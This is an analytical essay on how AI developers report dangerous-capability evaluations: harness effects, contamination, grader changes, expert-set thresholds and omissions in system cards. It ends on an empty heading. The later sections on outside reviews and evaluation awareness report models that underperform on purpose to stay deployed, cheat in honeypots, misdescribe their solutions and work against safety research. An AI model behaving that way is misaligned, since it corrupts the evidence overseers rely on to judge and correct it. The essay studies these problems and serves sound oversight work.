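The harness can change a score as much as a new model can. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, not dangerous ability, in which the player has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize runs the test, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

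In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories so that it could keep using earlier work. The difference in harness mattered more than how hard the model was set to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
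|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At high effort, the test cost about $19,000 in the better harness and about $41,000 in the standard one. A developer therefore can't assume that a low score on an expensive test reflects a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities.

ARC Prize decided to keep publishing both scores, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The other score shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A threshold disclosure needs this second kind of score, because people who misuse the model can use those tools too.

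OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%. The footnote about the changed harness mentions only Astra, and OpenAI had published a score of 7.78% for Sol two months earlier. The table therefore probably compares the two models in different harnesses, with some of the 92-point gap due to the harness.

MLE-Bench Revised is OpenAI's set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI first uses a harness with extra computing to produce a set of strong solutions. It then runs the model without that harness and scores each of the model's solutions by its percentile rank among the strong ones. This is a reasonable way to keep the test difficult, but the model's score comes from a weaker setup than one OpenAI already has. OpenAI has committed to using the best harnesses available, so a rule-out should also report what the model achieves with this one.

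Limits on time, turns and tokens lower scores, as a weak harness does. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reported that Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the challenges with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours, half as long as the full version, and OpenAI didn't publish a ten-hour score that would show how much the shorter limit matters.

A limit can also exaggerate the difference between two models. OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws stops a model after 300 turns. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, about a sevenfold difference. OpenAI left the 5.5% in the table but said in a footnote that it was an artefact of the turn limit, and that Sol had scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. On that figure, Astra's advantage is a little over threefold.

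### Remembered answers

OpenAI suspected that Astra's 100% on the original ExploitBench came partly from memory. In one task, for example, OpenAI gave the model the description and patch for a flaw from 2023, and the model failed to build a working attack. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to take control, for which ExploitBench gave it full credit.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% on recent flaws suggests that memory helped, but we can't tell how much because the two tests differ in other ways. The original gives credit for partial progress and for the best of five attempts. The newer one reports how often the model runs its own code, and it includes attacks on official releases of Chrome as well as on V8. OpenAI warned that some of its 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. A fairer comparison would use the same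 scoring rule for old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

Two scores for Astra on the newer test also differ without explanation. The announcement gives 39.0%, while an appendix that OpenAI added to the system card nearly three weeks later gives 31.5%. The card's change log doesn't mention a correction. OpenAI may have used different settings or run the test again, but readers can't tell which figure to use.

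Contamination usually raises scores, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. OpenAI's verdict that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity also had stronger support, including the trials in which Astra attacked current software using previously unknown flaws.

Graders can avoid giving a model credit for remembered flaws by checking which flaw it used. On ExploitGym, an AI judge must confirm that the attack exploited the intended flaw. Astra's attack with the 2024 flaw would have failed under that rule. But the rule would also reject an attack through a flaw the model had just discovered, which is more alarming than the skill the test is meant to measure. Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws on the newer version of ExploitBench. A developer that uses this rule should therefore report rejected attacks separately and say whether the flaw used was already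 known or newly discovered.

### When the grader changes

Checking a complicated answer can be almost as hard as producing it. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a test in which a model must find a real flaw in a large program and write an input that triggers it. They reported that the results depend on grading choices. The grader must decide whether the input triggers the intended flaw or crashes the program for some other reason.

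The public grader runs the input on the flawed program, on a version with the flaw fixed, and on the latest release. OpenAI used it for Sol in the summer of 2026 but later decided the grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause. For Astra, OpenAI added a second AI agent, which reviews the model's work and checks whether fixing the relevant code stops the input from working. OpenAI also suggested this improvement to the test's maintainer.

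The same model, Sol, scored 71.2% in July and 79.1% in September under a new grader. Astra scored 85.4%, which is 14.2 points above Sol's July score but only 6.3 points above its September score. OpenAI doesn't say whether it regraded Sol's old answers or ran the model again, so some of the change in Sol's score could come from a new run.

OpenAI changed the method on two other hacking tests at the same time:

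| Test | Sol in July | Sol in September | Astra | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% | The grader |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | 100% | The scoring rule and the systems that run the test |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.4% | The version of the test and the time limit |

On ExploitBench, the new rule gives credit for all 16 steps to any attack that runs the attacker's code. Previously, an attack that succeeded after completing only 12 of the steps earned 75%. On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit, which should have helped Sol, but Sol's score fell. OpenAI had also moved to an updated version of the benchmark that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during the test. That may explain the drop, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

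In all three cases, OpenAI published a new score for Sol beside Astra's, so readers can compare the models under similar rules. The changes would be much more troubling if Astra's card had relied on Sol's old scores. Two of the changes raised Sol's score and one accompanied a fall, which would be unexpected if OpenAI had been choosing rules to make the new model look better.

Outside testers' scores can also change between cards. In Sol's card, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of Sol scored 85% on SecureBio's test of rebuilding biological AI models. In Astra's card, OpenAI gave 83% for helpful-only Astra and 69% for Sol, both on the same six tasks. Astra therefore appears 14 points better than Sol in Astra's card, but 2 points worse when compared with the score in Sol's card. Neither card explains whether the lower score for Sol comes from different tasks, a different model version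 or different scoring.

### What readers need to recompute a score

A developer can choose any of these rules for good reasons, and readers don't have to agree with the choice if they can redo the calculation. For each test that contributes to a verdict, the card should print at least:

- the number of questions, and how many the model got right, got wrong, refused or cheated on;
- how the developer detected refusals and cheating, and what score it gave them;
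- the number of tries per question and the rule for combining them;
- the harness, the tools, the limits on time, turns and tokens, and how many runs hit a limit;
- the version of the test and of the grader, including any AI model that acted as a judge, and any questions left out;
- the previous model's score under the same rules, if any of them have changed.

For tests with several tries, one more small table would let readers work out pass@k for themselves. The developer runs each task $n$ times and prints how many tasks the model solved on no tries, on one try, on two tries and so on. If the model solved a task on $c$ of its $n$ tries, the chance that a random selection of $k$ tries includes at least one success is

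$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Averaging this over all the tasks gives pass@k for any $k$ up to $n$. For example, a task that the model solved on two of four tries counts as 50% in the average for one try, 83% for two and 100% for four. With four tries per task, the table needs only five numbers.

None of this would reveal a dangerous question or answer, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving it out. For the tacit-knowledge test, readers could work out all three scores from a single line giving Astra's 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals.

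## From scores to a verdict: setting the bar and weighing mixed results

Developers can't use a test score to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold until someone decides how high a score would be worrying. A developer that runs several tests must also decide what to conclude when the model passes some and fails others. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the leaders it advises also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. For GPT-6 Astra, they used an internal safeguards report, which the system card summarises for the public.

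### Bars taken from expert scores

OpenAI sets the bar at the 80th percentile of expert scores for three of its four High-level biology tests. For the fourth, it uses the experts' consensus.

| Test | Bar | What the bar represents | Experts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile, estimated from the 78th | 36 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 80th percentile | 19 |
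| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 12 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question | Not stated |

A bar of this kind is easy to understand, and another group could check it by recruiting more experts. But a percentile from a small group is imprecise. If a developer picks $n$ experts at random, the chance that all of them score below the true 80th percentile of their profession is

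$$0.8^{\,n}$$

The chance that every expert in a sample scores below the true 80th percentile is 7% for 12 experts, 1.4% for 19 and almost zero for 36. With 12 experts, even the range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest has only a 91% chance of containing the true 80th percentile. This uncertainty probably doesn't affect the result on TroubleshootingBench, where Astra was at least 12 points above the bar. It could affect the result on ProtocolQA, the only test of the four that Astra failed after adjustment for refusals. Astra's adjusted score was about 9 points below the bar, and OpenAI doesn't say how widely the 19 experts' scores varied.

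The tacit-knowledge bar is probably harder to reach than the others, because a group's most common answer is usually more reliable than even a good member's answer.

The choice of the 80th percentile is also debatable, because a novice could learn a lot from an average expert. The average virologist scored 22.1%, so a cautious developer could defend a bar of 22% instead of 31%. But answering separate questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, and a bar at the expert average might flag many harmless models. Astra clears both bars on the virology test. It failed only ProtocolQA, which it might have passed if the bar had been the expert average.

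### Bars taken from expert opinion

OpenAI relied on expert opinion to set the bars for its Critical-level biology tests. For the three new tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts. It wrote that each bar was difficult to set, called the approach preliminary and said it expected to change the bars as it learned more. It had surveyed 20 experts for the two tests it was retiring. The bar for the one test it kept, on predicting virus-shell packaging, also came from expert guidance and is preliminary.

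Unlike expert scores, which measure what people achieved, a survey like this collects guesses about what a dangerous model would achieve. The experts can't check these guesses because nobody has a model known to be capable of designing a new pathogen. The spread of their answers is therefore important, but OpenAI published only the resulting bars. If the 14 answers for one test were spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.80, the median would be 0.60, but a quarter of the experts would already be worried at 0.50. The lower figure is the more cautious choice for a rule-out.

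Readers also need to know what a poor method and a perfect one would score. OpenAI gives the first for the packaging test, where a simple baseline using an open protein model scores 0.288. Astra's 0.528 is 88% of the 0.600 bar, but most of that is available to anyone with the baseline. Measured from the baseline, Astra has covered

$$\frac{0.528 - 0.288}{0.600 - 0.288} \approx 77\%$$

of the distance to the bar.

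The difficulty of reaching the 0.60 bar on the SHP2 protein test depends on the best achievable score. The score is $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in the laboratory measurements that the model predicts. Some of that variation is random error, which even a perfect model can't predict. If 95% of the variation reflected real differences between proteins, the maximum score would be about 0.95, well above the bar. If only 65% did, the maximum would be about 0.65, so reaching 0.60 would require a nearly perfect model, and Astra's 0.40 would already be more than 60% of the maximum. OpenAI doesn't report how noisy the measurements are, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

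Two of the bars have a more specific justification. OpenAI set the bar for the test of how viruses and loops of DNA evolve together partly from a statistical baseline, which uses the mutations that recurred in other lines of the experiment. For the retired DNA-design test, it required the model to beat Ledidi, a free design program, 90% of the time. It reasoned that Ledidi is simple and widely available, so only a high win rate would suggest a real change in what people could do.

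OpenAI published the three new bars in the same card as Astra's first results on those tests. It didn't say when it had surveyed the experts, or whether it had already seen any model's scores when it chose the bars. Astra fell well short of all three, so a small adjustment to the bars would not have changed the verdict. Whether OpenAI chose the bars before seeing scores will matter more when a model comes close to them.

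### A bar without a number

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI ran five tests for the High threshold. One contains 41 real bugs from its research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% on this test, which OpenAI wrote was below its indicative threshold, without giving that threshold in its written account.

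A score of 78.05% is 32 bugs out of 41. If the bar is 80%, Astra missed it by one bug, and if it is 95%, by seven. Chance also matters on a test this small. If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of the bugs researchers meet, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on such bugs runs from about 63% to 88%. OpenAI could therefore be confident that Astra was below the bar only if the bar was above about 88%. Publishing the bar would not have revealed anything about the bugs.

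OpenAI pointed out that its models still solve only some of the difficult bugs. But the test includes only bugs that a researcher eventually fixed, so the human success rate is automatically 100%. A mid-career engineer who had never seen the 41 bugs might not fix them all. To connect the score to the threshold, OpenAI would need to give some of the bugs to engineers who hadn't worked on them and report how many they fixed in a set time.

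OpenAI's written results for the other four tests don't mention a bar. In one of them, NanoGPT, the model tries to shorten the training of a small language model. OpenAI reports that the best human solution cuts training time by 72.38%, but doesn't say whether matching it would count as a warning sign. It says that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautions that the test doesn't show an ability to run training at the largest scale. That limitation is fair, but if OpenAI can always discount a high score because the test is small-scale, the test can only count in favor of a rule-out.

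### How many passes are enough?

OpenAI has not published a rule for combining test results. In biology, it treated Astra as High after the model passed three of the four High tests, and as below Critical after it passed none of the four Critical tests. Readers can't tell from these decisions how OpenAI would classify a model that passed one or two tests.

The choice of rule has a large effect. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, a harmless model has a 20% chance, and the results are independent. If a model's chance of passing each test is $p$, its chance of passing at least $k$ of the four is

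$$\sum_{i=k}^{4} \binom{4}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{4-i}$$

| Passes needed for a rule-in | Chance of flagging a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.2% |

A developer that mainly fears missing a dangerous model should act on one or two passes and accept more false alarms. Real tests overlap, so four of them provide less information than the four in the table, and the rules differ less from one another in practice.

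The best rule also depends on what the tests measure. If each test covers a different skill that an attacker needs, failing any one is enough to rule the capability out, and ruling it in should require passing them all. If the tests cover the same skill in different ways, a failure may only mean that one test was faulty, and a single pass is a reason to worry. OpenAI's four Critical-level biology tests all concern biological design, so one pass would weaken the case for ruling the capability out even if the model failed the other three, though it wouldn't prove that the model was Critical.

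The best argument for a fixed rule is that people who have seen the results can nearly always find a reason to discount an inconvenient one. A test may be saturated, contaminated, or too unlike the real task. These reasons are often true, so even honest staff have trouble noticing that they look for them more eagerly when a launch is at stake. A fixed rule also holds every model to the same standard and lets outsiders check the verdict.

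The best argument for judgment comes from Astra's cybersecurity rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in this area if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A rule that required success on those challenges would have put Astra below Critical.

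OpenAI gave more weight to trials by its own experts. Astra not only broke into a browser but also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. A browser and an operating system do not clearly count as "many" systems, but OpenAI still chose the more severe rating. OpenAI had also cited expert assessments alongside the test results in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical. It would have been hard to write a rule in advance that gave the right weight to trials like these.

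In that case judgment raised the rating. Selective reporting is a bigger danger when judgment lowers a rating, so a developer could make lowering harder. It could publish a default rule, such as two passes out of four, and let its experts raise the resulting rating whenever they are worried. They could lower it only with new and better evidence, and the developer would have to publish their reasons. OpenAI's biology verdict comes close to this, because the company kept the High rating despite doubting two of the tests Astra passed.

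### OpenAI's change of verdict on self-improvement

In July 2026, OpenAI rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It reached the same verdict on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 17 November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought the rating was to be expected and praised OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging". But OpenAI said only that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached that level earlier.

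A verdict can change because the model is better, because the tests or bars are different, or because the developer weighs the same kind of evidence differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps readers investigate the cause by separating the evaluations used to assess the High level from additional "informational" ones. The September card put all five self-improvement tests in one list. This separation shows readers which tests count, but not how to combine the results.

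As with the replaced tests, the most useful comparison would be the older model's results under the new method, in this case GPT-6 Astra's results on the November tests, judged against the November bars. The verdict on GPT-6.2 Sol shows that OpenAI's November assessment can distinguish between two current models, but it doesn't show whether Astra would reach the threshold.

OpenAI also has an overall measure, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, which Mowshowitz covers in his review directly after the self-improvement assessment. It is named after an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's version gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fits them so that the expected score is

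$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that were never run on the same tests, and it can keep rising after individual tests saturate. This makes it good for seeing whether progress is speeding up. It is less suited to a threshold verdict, because no score corresponds to a capable research engineer. Someone has to choose the bar and the benchmarks. The index could also grow faster because of more computing power or better human ideas, not only because AI is helping with research.

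Evidence from within OpenAI is closer to what the threshold describes, because the threshold is defined by how much the model helps researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, studies this question. It covers how much staff use AI agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, how researchers divide their time, what they think of AI, what code they change and what experiments they run. It also lists the capabilities index as a measure of output.

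Some evidence of this kind existed around the time of the September verdict. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a chart in which OpenAI's daily spending on agents per researcher rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000, enough to pay an engineer in many places.

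That spending doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in September, because money spent on agents isn't the same as faster research. Some of it may pay for failed attempts, and the agents may speed up only part of the work. If they make a share $f$ of a researcher's work $k$ times faster, the researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If agents make half of a researcher's work five times faster, the researcher works only about 1.7 times as fast overall. But such a sharp change in how researchers worked was still relevant to a threshold about helping them. OpenAI's self-improvement assessment of Astra covers only the five tests. It should also have included the spending figures and explained why they didn't change the verdict.

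OpenAI probably would have saved little money by avoiding a High rating in September, because Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity had already led the company to put its strongest safeguards in place. Other borderline verdicts matter less for the same reason. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models were Critical in biology but wasn't confident, and he wrote that he would worry more if they weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. He was less reassured about self-improvement, where he expected OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks to fall short if they were ever needed.

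### Anthropic's rule-outs by judgment

Anthropic faced the problem of saturated tests earlier. In February 2026, it used subjective assessments, including a survey of its own staff, to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its capability threshold for AI research.

Asking staff is reasonable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from people writing all the code to agents writing and editing it, sometimes whole files at a time. People who work with these agents every day see failures that don't show up in short tests, such as losing track of a long project or misjudging what matters. They can also tell whether a model saves them time on real work, which is closer to what the threshold describes than a benchmark score is.

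But staff have an interest in their employer's success, and they may share the same blind spots. They also judge how the model performs with current tools, while a threshold is about what it could do with better ones. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks the model has reached the threshold, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. This figure doesn't account for the chance that the majority is wrong.

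A company can also bias a survey by rechecking only the answers that surprise it. Suppose 4 of 20 employees say the model has reached the threshold and 16 say it hasn't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and would change their answer if asked again. If the company rechecks only the 4 who said yes, one of them switches and the count falls to 3. If it rechecks everyone, 4 of the 16 who said no also switch, and the count rises to 7. A company should therefore recheck both kinds of answer and publish the original counts with the revised ones.

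Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 made the rule-out less important. Such a report can address whether the model would cause serious harm even if it were more capable than the company believed. The answer depends on the model's abilities, its behaviour and whether people would catch it. This approach is sounder when the capability verdict is uncertain, because one mistaken judgment about ability no longer decides the outcome. But it requires good evidence about behaviour, and such evidence can be misleading if the model recognises tests.

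The wording of a threshold can also change between Anthropic's risk reports, as it did for two thresholds in August 2026. A company may have good reasons to reword a threshold, for instance if the old text described the danger badly. But as with a replaced test, it should also judge the new model under the old wording at least once and say whether the verdict would have been different.

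## What outside reviews find, and whether omissions lean one way

Some outside reviewers compare many developers' reports, mainly to see how much each developer discloses. Others read one report closely and ask whether its results support its conclusions. Most work from published documents, so they can find weak arguments and missing numbers, but not tests that a developer ran and never mentioned.

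### How much each company publishes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared seven developers in July 2025. For one leading model from each, it recorded which tests of dangerous capabilities the developer had reported, in how much detail and over how many pages.

| Developer and model | Pages in the document | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Pages on outside tests |
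|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | None | None listed |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | None | None listed |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | None | None listed |

Only the first three companies published numerical results for dangerous capabilities. Meta wrote that it had tested its model for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no scores. The other three may have run tests and kept the results private.

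Page counts are a rough measure, and the ranking depends on which pages a reader counts. OpenAI gave outside tests more than twice as much space as Anthropic did, in a document about a quarter as long. A long section can also contain a weak argument. The institute credited Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on automated AI research, but that section included the 42 hard software tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and the near-duplicates test, which Anthropic set aside after both its models had passed. Readers could find those problems only because Anthropic printed the numbers, and they can't check Meta's tests in the same way.

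AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in 2025 that evaluation reports often do not support their conclusions. This criticism is about how developers get from a score to a conclusion, which a page count can't assess, and it still applies to some of the 2026 cards. For example, the bar for Astra's test on real research bugs is unstated, so readers can't tell how the score leads to the conclusion.

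A newer comparison, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, turns 28 model cards from nine labs into a set of trading cards and invites readers to look for gaps in the reporting. Sixteen of the 28 come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A comparison that lists one number per test depends on which number the developer chose. For example, the entry for GPT-6 Astra gives 99.9 for the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 but omits the much lower score from the standard harness.

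### A close reading of the Fable 5 card

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's 2026 card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula is a Norwegian research institute, and CAISS is its Centre for AI Security and Safety. The reviewers assessed the reporting and did not test the models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them when Simula published its summary, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US order that barred foreign nationals from using them.

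The reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some of those results depend on Anthropic's internal software, on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

This problem is worse for a rule-out than for a product benchmark. To correct a mistaken rule-out, outsiders have to draw out more of the model's ability than its developer did, usually with less money and less access.

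Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported three unfavorable results in the card "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The card also shows that the model has weaker protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and that it handles the risk of self-harm less well than before. The reviewers called this way of reporting the results the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

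Anthropic's launch announcement was also reassuring. It described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the card for details. This description can be accurate despite the sevenfold increase, because it covers the overall level in Anthropic's own automated assessment, while the increase concerns one kind of behaviour. Suppose an assessment covers 20 behaviours, and a model shows 19 of them in 4% of trials each and the last one in 1%. If the last one rises to 7%, the average only moves from 3.85% to 4.15%. A summary that gave just the average would be correct but would omit the change that a safety researcher most needs to know about.

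A sevenfold increase could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so how alarming it is also depends on the starting rate. A summary should give both rates and name any serious regression next to the overall result.

Simula judged that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify it and understates how serious the regressions are. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contamination and about how its models compare with others. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Simula also objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which Anthropic replaced in a later edition of the card with a fallback to an Opus model.

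These findings are only indirect evidence about capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its specific capabilities. The regressions that Simula lists are of this kind because they concern what the model tends to do and how well its protections work. They matter for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, but they don't suggest that Anthropic underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic also writes that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests that someone built, which is a much narrower claim than most readers of a launch announcement would assume.

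### When the model recognises the test

A card can report a problem accurately and still leave readers unable to judge how much it matters. In November 2026 the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) made this complaint about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, and an investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice.

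Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema argued that confusing wording and incomplete results made this share hard to interpret. The larger complaint was that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. If awareness of a possible test changed the model's choice in 43% of the audits, readers need to know whether it would otherwise have behaved worse.

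An outside experiment published the day before gives one tentative answer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

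If these figures carried over to a whole audit, the effect would be large. Let $w$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, $b_1$ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and $b_0$ its rate in the others. The audit then measures

$$b = w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_0$$

With $w = 0.43$, $b_1 = 7\%$ and $b_0 = 34\%$, the measured rate is about 22%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, the true rate would be 34%, about 1.5 times the measured rate. For the 5.1 models, the equivalent figures give a measured rate of just under 56% instead of 57%.

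This is only an illustration. It combines Anthropic's audits with a single environment, which the author chose because it showed the most telling change. But it supports cheema's main point. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the share of test-aware transcripts rose from 35% to 43%, while the effect of the added line grew from 4 percentage points to 27. The share alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how far readers should distrust the audits.

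peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of honeypots. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, and at first the author thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in a task taken from an ordinary benchmark. The author's tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and behaves much better mainly in situations that it can recognise as traps.

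Evaluation awareness can also affect capability results. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's tests of Muse Spark, a model from Meta. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and deliberately underperformed to stay in deployment. If a model does this on a test of dangerous skills, the developer is more likely to rule out a dangerous capability. But evaluation awareness may not make every model look safer. A model that concludes it is in a simulation, where nobody will be hurt, might behave worse than usual. A developer therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehavior is higher than the measured one, and needs to run the same scenarios with and without signs of a test.

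### What reviewers cannot see

Reviewers sometimes get access to unpublished material, but on the developer's terms. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

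Jurkovic and colleagues deserve credit for stating these terms at the top, so that readers know this review was published intact. Readers still can't tell from the statement whether a developer has ever blocked another review, because the public wouldn't know about a blocked review unless someone disclosed it. Published outside reviews could therefore be a selected sample in the same way as published test results. The reviewers agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

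Even a hostile reviewer with plenty of time can't detect some omissions from documents alone. Suppose a card reports four tests, and the model scored below the bar on each. The developer may have run only those four, or it may have run nine and left out five, including some on which the model reached the bar. The card could be identical in both cases. Reviewers can't spot an omitted test that was never mentioned in print, but they can catch one that an earlier card included or that the developer mentions elsewhere, which is how readers know that OpenAI ran Astra on Monorepo-Bench.

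Readers therefore can't tell from an outside review how much a developer left out, and even a favourable review doesn't rule out omissions. The 2026 audit of 13 providers' documentation also found that none gave outsiders everything they needed to connect a published test to the version of the system in use.

### Do the gaps make models look less dangerous?

An incomplete report tends to understate danger even if nobody intends it to. A rule-out depends on the highest score that the model reached under any reasonable setup. If $R$ is the set of runs that the developer made and $P$ is the part it published, then

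$$\max_{i \in P} s_i \;\leq\; \max_{i \in R} s_i$$

If a developer makes ten runs with different setups and publishes seven chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that it leaves out the best run. Random omissions can therefore lower the reported maximum but never raise it, even though they don't bias the average.

Weak elicitation works in the same direction, because a method that nobody tried is also a missing run. Anthropic's admission that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques is an example. The other cases for which there is good public evidence look like this:

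| Gap or scoring choice | Effect on the model's apparent capability | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests of o1 used an earlier checkpoint | Lower | Unknown, but OpenAI could have released it at Medium too |
| The weapons-planning trial for Claude Sonnet 4 used an earlier snapshot | Probably lower | Probably none |
| OpenAI's discussion of GPT-5.5 and self-improvement gave no Pro scores | Probably lower | Unknown |
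| Astra's card gave no score on Monorepo-Bench | Probably lower | Probably none by itself |
| OpenAI gave zero to Astra's invalid attempts on PostTrainBench Lite | Lower, if there were any | Unknown |
| OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes in biology | Higher | Moved one of four tests above its bar |
| Astra may have remembered answers on ExploitBench | Higher | Probably none, given the other evidence |

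The first four rows cover missing or outdated results, and all four probably make the model look less capable. The last three concern scoring and contamination, and some make the model look more capable while others make it look less so. OpenAI explained all three in its documents, so readers could allow for them.

The table isn't a random sample, because critics of AI companies look harder for understated danger than for overstated danger, and would complain less about a developer that exaggerated a risk. The table also contains no case where a gap clearly changed a verdict. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers ran fewer and weaker tests than they should, without anyone selecting results.

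### The resignation of David Robinson

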